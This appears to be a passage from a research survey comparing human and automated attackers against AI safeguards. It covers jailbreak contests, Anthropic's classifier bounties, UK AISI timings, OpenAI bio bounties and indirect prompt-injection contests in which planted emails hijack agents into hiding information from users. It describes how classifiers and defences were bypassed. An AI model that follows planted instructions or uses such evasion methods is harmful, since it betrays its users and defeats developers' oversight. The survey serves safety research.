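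The people had several advantages. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same request in turn, without seeing each other's work. They could hold a conversation of any length, adjust to each reply, and choose among three settings for how random the model's answers were. Their attempts cost far more than the automated attacks, which had to succeed with a single message. The automated attacks were limited by a number of steps or an amount of computation, and there is no fair way to convert either into minutes of human work.

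Some of the differences favoured the automated attacks. Two of the six could use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to a message would help, while the people had only a chat window. The researchers also judged human attacks more strictly, requiring at least two people and a language model to agree that an attack had worked, compared with one person and the same language model for an automated attack. The language model rejected 6% to 12% of the human successes that the reviewers had approved, so the true human rates may be a little higher.

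Being able to hold a conversation probably made the biggest difference. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. Counting only attacks that worked with the first message would have lowered the average human success rate across the four defences from 71% to about 6%, below that of the combined automated attacks. The lower figure understates what people could do with one message, because they had no reason to hurry and would have attacked differently under that limit. But it shows that much of the gap could come from the rules rather than human skill. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers.

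People and automated attacks also each find weaknesses that the other misses. RR looked weaker than Cygnet in automated tests, but people broke Cygnet more often. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods with access to a model's internals can find. It also cites evidence that the most capable language models now match experienced people as attackers.

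The study had no group of beginners, so it can't show how much the attackers' experience contributed. A novice with 30 minutes and an unlimited conversation might have done nearly as well, or much worse. The attackers' comments suggest they had to learn each defence separately. One had relied on a tactic against Cygnet, found it almost useless against LAT, and had to develop another. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, which left time to change approach.

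The same attackers had more trouble with biosecurity, a subject in which none of them had technical experience. Li and colleagues gave them a model from which other researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, and asked them to recover answers to 43 questions. The attackers struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit. The attackers then spent 240 hours in total, more than five hours per question. They still succeeded on a smaller share of questions than in any of the HarmBench tests, although they beat the six automated attacks combined by about 26 percentage points.

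Li and colleagues suspect that recovering such technical material takes expertise in the subject as well as in attacking models. That is plausible, since it is hard to steer a model towards a correct answer without knowing what one looks like. But the defence and the questions also differed, and the researchers did not try the experiment with biologists.

### Did expertise matter more as defences improved?

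There is good evidence that anybody could break the early chatbots. Crowdworkers reported success in about a third of their attempts, contestants solved nearly all of HackAPrompt within days, and people without special knowledge succeeded in the 92-person study. One could also read these results as showing that only skilled people could break the better-defended chatbots that followed.

The second half is harder to establish. Experienced people beat the defences of 2024, but nobody tested whether beginners could. Skill also made some difference against the weaker systems, both among Anthropic's crowdworkers and in the 92-person study. To settle the question, a study would have to give the same novices and experts equal time against both weak and strong defences, and none of these did.

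Some later evidence points the other way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares attacks that experts assembled from a pool of known techniques with attacks that a computer assembled at random from the same pool. The experts' attacks worked more often against every model, but their advantage was typically largest where the safeguards were weakest. On the two most vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini, the experts' attacks did best in nearly the same subject areas as the random ones. The experts seem to have made better use of known weak points without finding new ones. However, random search is not equivalent to a human beginner, and the experts had not tailored their attacks to any one model.

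Both patterns can hold, because the gap between novices and experts depends on how often attacks work at all. Suppose an expert always has three times a novice's odds of success. If the novice succeeds 90% of the time, the expert succeeds only slightly more often, at 96%. If the novice succeeds 30% of the time, the expert reaches 56%. Against a strong defence that holds the novice to 1%, the expert gets only about 3%. The gap in percentage points is therefore widest against defences of middling strength, and improving a weak defence can widen it before narrowing it.

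The difference between 1% and 3% can still matter a great deal to someone who needs only one success. If each try is independent, the novice has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and the expert has about a 78% chance.

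## Skilled attackers against safeguards built to stop them, 2025 to 2026

Early chatbots relied mostly on their training to refuse harmful requests. By 2025 several companies had added safeguards around their strongest models, mainly to stop people from getting help with biological or chemical weapons. Some then paid outsiders to attack these systems and recorded how long the attacks took. The hours experts needed became a rough measure of resistance, because success rates per attempt had fallen too low to be informative.

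### What an attacker has to get past

Refusal training teaches the model to decline some requests. Classifiers score the user's messages, the model's answers or both, and block anything that scores too high. Account monitoring identifies people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, so the developer can investigate or ban them. Fast repair means adjusting or retraining the safeguards soon after someone finds a way through.

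Classifiers seem to provide most of the protection. For the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, researchers at Anthropic took a random tenth of the queries from a contest against their safeguards and ran them on systems with different layers of protection. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because attackers had altered their questions so heavily to get them through. Refusal training lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the user's messages cut it to 2%, and adding another on the model's answers cut it to 0.5%. Attackers by then had years of practice at beating refusal training and almost none with these classifiers, which may have widened the gap between the two.

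To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote training examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and software translated them, reworded them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier that checks answers estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once that likelihood passes a threshold.

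A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but wrongly refuses more requests. Anthropic's first prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 refusals per million conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, this version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so they affect chemists and their students more than most people. Monitoring and repair mainly take staff time, since someone has to investigate the flagged accounts.

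### An invited contest with no winner

Anthropic tested the strict prototype through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They included university professors, contractors who attack language models for a living, and newcomers. About 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

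Participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if that single method got detailed answers to all ten. To judge detail, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist. A participant's answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. For most of the contest, participants could see which answers had passed and resubmit once.

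Anthropic estimated that participants put in 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs calibrated with the participants' own reports. The paper's summary gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000".

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of 113 reports, nine passed on more than six questions. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and no participant passed on more than six even with all of their reports combined. One report had at first seemed to answer every question, but only because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. An attacker outside a contest could also use such a bug.

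Even the partial successes may overstate how well the attackers did. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, because a long or loosely related answer can match many points on a checklist without being very useful. The successful reports did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that still worked on models without classifiers, such as one from Pliny the Liberator, a prolific pseudonymous jailbreaker.

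The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports passing on the easiest and only four on the hardest. Someone could therefore be good at breaking the system and still be far from a universal method. The paper argues that such partial success would be little help to a person who needs assistance with every step of a long process. In a simplified version of its calculation, someone with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. The paper presents its model as an illustration, and assuming independence understates the attacker's chances, since a method that works on one question often works on similar ones.

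### A public test with one

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long demonstration to the public. The *Constitutional Classifiers* post reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet over roughly 3,700 combined hours. They had to pass eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. The post's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

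The safeguards held for five days. Over the last two days, four of the 339 participants (about 1.2%) passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The other two passed without a method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

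A crowd that put in about as many hours as the invited group broke a system that the invited group had not. Luck could partly explain this, because if universal jailbreaks occurred at random at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of attempts would produce none about 28% of the time. Luck is a much weaker explanation for four people getting answers to every question when nobody had done so before. However, the rules differed in ways that make this comparison less direct, since the bounty judged each report separately and the demonstration let people change methods between levels.

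The demonstration's terms were easier than the bounty's in at least one important way. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and they could keep trying, whereas bounty participants got one resubmission. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but people usually just ran it again. The demonstration also had eight questions instead of ten, all in one field. Its classifiers were probably less strict too, because Anthropic had by then built the version that refused far fewer harmless requests. It is impossible to say how much each change contributed.

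Anthropic did not change the classifiers all week, so participants faced a fixed system, like the copies shogi professionals practiced against. The late successes fit a pattern of people gradually learning one opponent. Prize money may also have helped, though Anthropic announced the prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 only on the third day. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

The post points out that a real attacker would have no grader. The attacker would have to follow a set of instructions to find out whether it was right. Domain skill might partly replace the grader, but none of these contests tested that.

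### The cheaper successor

Further attacks exposed a flaw in the design of the early classifiers. One checked only the user's messages and the other checked only the model's answers, so attackers could make the messages and the answers each look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a replacement that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

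This check cost more to run, so Anthropic applied it selectively. If a first check costs c₁ per conversation, a second costs c₂, and a fraction f of conversations goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

In the first two-stage design, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, which gives an average of 43% of c₂. The final design uses a linear probe for the first check, which is a weighted sum of numbers the language model has already computed while writing its answer. Training sets the weights so that the sum is high when an exchange is turning harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so the average falls to about 5.5% of c₂, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. For exchanges that reach the second check, the system combines both scores, which works better than using either alone because the two checks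 tend to make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe alone had wrongly flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

Anthropic ran bounties against four safeguard designs, this time with eight questions. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

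| Design | Running cost (older design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

As a group, the newer designs look better than the older one, with eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in their favour 4% to 5% of the time. The evidence for the final design alone is weaker. At the older design's rate, its 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't when one person makes thousands of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. The designs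 also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through. The fall in running cost is not in doubt.

The table lists zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design because the bounty's participants found none in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

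Some successful attacks also made the model less accurate. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A person who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive bad instructions without knowing it. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that lowers accuracy less than either did.

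### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the earlier system, but more than seven hours to invent a new one that worked on the later system. Both jailbreaks were universal and got the systems to answer questions about biological misuse.

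The institute's experts had broken every system they tested, with methods that made each one answer almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. Their results cover models released up to October 2025, so they are not direct evidence about the systems of 2026.

The fortyfold increase compares two systems in one heavily defended subject. The improvement had been much smaller in other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. In data from a contest on attacking AI agents, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute credits the improvement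 to the work companies put into their defences.

Seven hours is far less than the thousands spent in Anthropic's contests, partly because a crowd's total includes everyone who failed. The four people or teams who fully broke Anthropic's older classifiers reported an average of 27 hours each, or 108 in all. Anthropic doesn't give the total hours for that design, but at the pace of its final test, about 114 attempts an hour, 695,000 attempts would take around 6,100 hours. On that rough estimate, the successful attackers accounted for about 2% of the hours, so a particular person can get through much faster than a large total suggests.

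Whether experts can reliably beat these systems depends on who the experts are. The institute's team succeeded every time, though it worked closely with the companies whose systems it tested. Elsewhere, success was rare even among people who had chosen to take part. About one in 85 participants in Anthropic's demonstration passed every level. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than its experts, but neither it nor Anthropic measured this. As with the early chatbots, nobody has compared equally patient novices and experts.

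### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests for biology, under terms that reveal much less. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions using one universal prompt, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty*. It then made the same offer for GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty*. Each contest had a separate $10,000 prize for getting all ten answers using several prompts.

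The contest for GPT-5.5 opened in April 2026, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. This time there were five questions, and participants had to put them to the model through the Codex desktop program. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. OpenAI invited some attackers it already trusted and vetted other applicants for experience in security, biosecurity or attacking AI, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

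On 9 July OpenAI turned the contest into a permanent private program and added GPT-5.6 alongside GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the program doubled the reward to $50,000 for either model and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won. It may have doubled the GPT-5.5 prize less than three weeks before that model's testing ended because nobody had claimed it, or because it wanted better attackers for the new program. Without the number of participants, their hours or their partial successes, the contest provides almost no public evidence about how well either model resists experts.

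### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. HEAL Security, a computer security website, reports the company's claim that participants in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours before the launch.

Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards with a group of cooperating AI agents and posted what looked like answers on restricted cyber and chemistry topics. Anthropic replied that the examples did not show a real bypass of its core safeguards, the classifiers. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as disputed. The posted answers can't settle the matter by themselves, because much of what a model will say about chemistry or computer security is also in textbooks, and a few answers don't show that a method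 works across a whole subject.

On 12 June, a different jailbreak led the US government to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the method narrow and non-universal, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass.

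Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security company, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that experts had got Fable 5 to help find and patch bugs, and she considered this intended behavior. Her view is informed, but it reached the public through one side of the dispute. According to the statement, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence at that point.

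People disagreed so widely partly because "jailbreak" covers both a universal method and a single request that a model arguably should have declined. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released a first framework for rating how serious a jailbreak of cyber safeguards is.

### How much a contest without a winner proves

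If a group of attackers finds universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it finds none in T hours is e^(−rT), which is 5% when rT is about 3. A contest with no winner therefore rules out only rates above about 3/T, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with an average of one every 1,600 hours or so. The 1,000 hours on Fable 5 are compatible with one every 330 hours, about a month of full-time work for two people.

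Even that applies only to people like those who took part, working about as hard. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty, or roughly $20 per estimated hour. Nearly $3,000 of that was for filling in surveys, and most of the total presumably went to a few people. The demonstration's prizes averaged about $15 an hour, and all but four entrants earned nothing. The expected pay from a single large prize can be even lower. Someone who thinks 100 hours of work would give them a 2% chance at OpenAI's $50,000 can expect $10 an hour. People with that much skill usually have better offers, so a contest may end without a winner because few of them tried for long.

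Anthropic also paid in full for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Once participants reached that level of detail, they had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack. The paper acknowledges that better incentives might have led to a stronger attack.

Vetting brings in skilled people but keeps out those who might misuse what they find, including some of the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. It can also miss the best legitimate testers, such as the experts who broke the two-stage design from outside the bounty.

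OpenAI has a good reason for its secrecy agreement, since a published universal jailbreak would help people who want to misuse the model. But the agreement means outsiders cannot tell whether everyone failed to break the system or whether those who succeeded agreed not to talk. It may also discourage attackers who work for reputation instead of money, because they could not describe what they had done. Anthropic's papers avoid part of the problem by reporting the numbers of attempts, hours and failures, so outsiders can at least check the arithmetic.

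### How long a jailbreak lasts

Finding a universal jailbreak takes expertise, but anyone who obtains one may be able to use it, even without expertise, until it stops working. In Anthropic's demonstration, a jailbreak would work until the end of the week because the company had committed to changing nothing. A company running a real service could watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and retrain them when it discovers a new attack. Attackers in a bounty can trigger the classifiers thousands of times without risk, but a customer who did so might lose the account long before finding a jailbreak.

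None of these contests measured how quickly companies repair a jailbreak or how often its discoverer can find another. Anthropic's successive designs offer a hint, since each came after attacks on earlier versions and people still found at least one high-risk attack on every design in the table. This resembles what happened when researchers retrained their attackers against each repaired version of KataGo.

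Patching seems to matter to people who sell illicit services. In August 2026 the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a subscription chatbot with no safeguards. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that such tools keep working longer than jailbroken versions of mainstream chatbots, which stop working once their makers patch them. Prices on the forum started at $35 a month. Sophos asked the cheapest version on the seller's website for simple malware and got source code, which it did not run.

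Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. A developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running, and whoever runs it can cheaply remove its refusal training. Customers of such a service need no skill at jailbreaking, but the model they use is probably weaker than the best closed ones. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the best closed models four to eight months ahead of open ones.

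## People and automated attackers compete to hijack AI agents, 2025 to 2026

People who jailbreak a chatbot attack the model they are talking to, usually to get information from it. Strangers can also attack an AI agent through indirect prompt injection, by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and files it reads. The agent can then follow those instructions and send messages, change files or spend money. The victim is usually the agent's user, who may never find out.

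Large public contests in 2025 measured how often people could hijack agents. Researchers also built automated attackers and tested some of them on the same tasks, so people and machines can be compared as attackers.

### One email among many

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. To win, the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The agent's log would record the action, but few users read such logs, so most would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

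An earlier contest suggests that this route works much better than typing a request to the agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives these success rates from March and April 2025, when people attacked simulated agents by both routes.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacker talks to the agent | Attacker plants text for it to read |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
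| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap is widest for prohibited actions, where planted text worked almost nine times as often. Entrants chose what to attack, and the tasks differed between the two columns, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But the pattern fits CAISI's point that agents receive instructions and outside material in one combined input.

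### Two public contests

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran that contest and another late in 2025. AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute supported both.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
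| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The rates in the previous table are higher than 3.4% because they count successes per user session, and a session can presumably include several attempts.

The two contests had similar success rates per attempt, but the second was harder. Attackers could use only planted text, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide from the user what it had done. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer showed any sign of it.

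In the spring contest, people broke every model in every scenario. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. An unskilled person with a copy of the collection could therefore have done well, at least until developers responded to it.

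Attack success rates varied much more between models in the second contest. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. People successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main contest (the other four were in a pilot round), but Opus in only 13. Anthropic had proposed the contest and advised on its design, but entrants saw only random names for the models, so they could not have gone easier on a particular company.

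The results for Opus show that an average success rate per attempt can mislead. Entrants attacked it about 12,000 times. If they had divided those attempts evenly among the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, Opus would have withstood every attack in about seven scenarios by luck. It did so in 24. Entrants did not divide their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but Opus was probably much harder to break in some scenarios than in others.

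More capable models were not clearly safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship that could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a company trains its models seemed to matter more than capability.

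These rates do not show how often agents get hijacked in ordinary use. Entrants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find out or guess. The organisers also asked companies to switch off separate filters, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. That reasoning made attacks somewhat less likely to work on Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways.

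### Fifty people did most of it

The 50 most active participants in the late 2025 contest, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

Much of the difference came from effort, so it is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks. If the same 50 people led both counts, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's. They may still have been more skilled, since they could have spent more of their attempts on the hardest models or used many attempts to test small changes. Effort was similarly concentrated among Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, when about 50 people made most of the attempts.

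Skill is easier to see in how widely an attack worked. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. Each of the four leading groups came from a single person. The largest contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Its inventor had found something close to a general method, while most entrants had to start again for each scenario.

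Knowing the general type of an attack helped much less. A language model sorted the attempts into 27 types, such as pretending to have authority or claiming urgency. The best type worked 4.3% of the time, and all but three of the others worked between 3% and 4.1%. An attempt could belong to several types, which makes the comparison less precise. Even so, spending an hour learning the list would not have made someone one of the four.

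Attacks transferred mostly from hard targets to easy ones, so attackers who practised on a difficult model could often reuse their attacks elsewhere. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. Pelrine's method in Go had also transferred between programs, because they shared a weakness.

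When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, though attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. That rate is good enough for an attacker who can send a second email, but Pelrine's ring attack in Go had been far more consistent.

### Twelve defences and a crowd

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests reveal little about how the defence would fare against an attacker who studies it and adapts. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences. Some gave the model extra instructions, some trained it on known attacks, and others filtered suspicious text. Two relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

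Attack success rates against most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. A filter called PIGuard held up better, but an automated attack still succeeded 49% to 71% of the time, depending on which model the filter protected.

They used several automated methods. In the one they later compared with people, a language model proposed attacks, software tried them on the target, and a second language model scored how close each came to succeeding. The software kept a varied set of the best attacks, which the first model used to write new ones. This method could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

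The MELON defence has a hidden test, which runs the agent a second time on a harmless request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On one model, the automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without being told about the test. Full knowledge of the defence raised its success rate to 95%.

Automated attacks had also improved since 2024. Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences, is the technique behind RR, which had resisted automated attacks far better than it resisted experienced people in the study by Li and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues trained an automated attacker that reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, using harmful requests from the same collection as Li and colleagues. The two tests were not identical. The new attacker had much more computation, and it could learn from the probabilities that the target model assigned to a harmful answer,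 which a person using a chat window does not see.

For the human side, the researchers held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 participants tried to hijack simulated agents in 40 challenges, and they beat every challenge. They could watch what the agent did after each attempt. Shorter attacks scored more points, so people had a reason to keep improving an attack after it first worked.

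Some defences reduced how often people succeeded. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Others did not visibly help. A defence called Spotlighting marks text to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted content. People succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%), though practice on the unprotected version may explain the rise.

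### Why people won one comparison and lost another

People and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues concluded that human attackers were still worth using.

However, the 100% is the whole crowd's combined result. If 20 people tried a problem independently, each with only a 20% chance of solving it, at least one would succeed almost 99% of the time. The search ran once on each problem, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved its result considerably.

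Only three people attempted all 29 problems. The best succeeded on 75%, about two problems more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. On this evidence, the search was about as good as a strong individual. The comparison is rough because people put more effort into some problems than others, while the search followed the same procedure on each.

In a different collection of red-teaming challenges, automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5% and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% of users automated anything. This seems to contradict the crowd's victory.

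The two results are compatible because Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone in a crowd could solve a problem, while the other figures compare typical results from each approach. A crowd can include someone who beats a machine even when most of its members would lose to it.

People chose for themselves whether to automate their attacks, and those able to write suitable software were probably more skilled than the average user to begin with. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the person and not the software. Unlike the search, these attacks were not fully automatic, since a person had to decide what to automate and how.

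The type of problem matters too. Automation did best on challenges that required working systematically through many possibilities. On some that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as automation. A contest made up mostly of one kind of problem would favour one side.

### An attacker and its defenders learn together

In both comparisons, the targets stayed the same while attackers worked on them. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained against defenders that were learning to resist. OpenAI had earlier trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The company chose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, partly because skilled people also learn by trying things and building on what works.

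Each training round began with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching the web or fixing a program (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). GPT-Red received a harmful goal and could change one thing the agent would read, such as a search result or a file. It could test draft attacks on the defending agent and revise them based on the results before submitting a final one.

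GPT-Red earned a reward if its final attack achieved its goal within the rules, and nothing if it broke them. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack but also had to complete its original task, so it could not succeed by refusing to do anything. Both then learned from the result. As the defenders learned to stop one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeded less often until it found another.

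Feedback helped automated attackers, as it helps people. In a separate test, the researchers let one attacker see each result and revise its next attempt, while another made the same number of independent attempts. The first succeeded more often, and its lead was largest when both had many attempts.

With only one defender, early versions of GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks. The researchers therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which pushed GPT-Red to look for each one's weakness. DeepMind had used a similar idea in AlphaStar's league, and Tseng and colleagues had suggested it for Go.

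OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent commercial model. Few human attackers are likely to have had comparable practice.

### What 84% against 13% means

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios from the late 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did considerably better when it could query the target.

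The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person had broken. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average success rate. The share of broken scenarios would also be higher than 13%, unless OpenAI's copy differed a great deal from the original. Dziemian and colleagues collected 109 successful attacks against GPT-5.1, taking at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, so the attacks must have come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or nearly a third.

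If so, GPT-Red beat the average human attack by a very wide margin, but the figures do not compare it with the best person or with the whole crowd. The choice of human comparison can matter a lot. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the crowd solved every problem, but two of the three people who attempted all of them lost to a much simpler automated attacker.

Access was also unequal. People in the contest could test their attacks and see how the agent responded. GPT-Red had a tool that could return the agent's full sequence of actions, the probabilities the agent had assigned to its words, and feedback from other language models. GPT-Red had also trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.1 may have been one of them. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, so it could not have memorised the answers, but it probably had far more information than any entrant about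 how OpenAI's models fail.

OpenAI ran this test and developed both the attacker, GPT-Red, and the target. It keeps GPT-Red for internal use because the system would help criminals, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

Wallace and colleagues add that their result does not make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it has not. The history of one attack supports this caveat. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that a model could mistake planted text for its own earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's post calls a novel class of attack. However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed imitation of a model's reasoning among the common strategies in the spring 2025 contest, and it was the most successful type of attack in the contest later that year.

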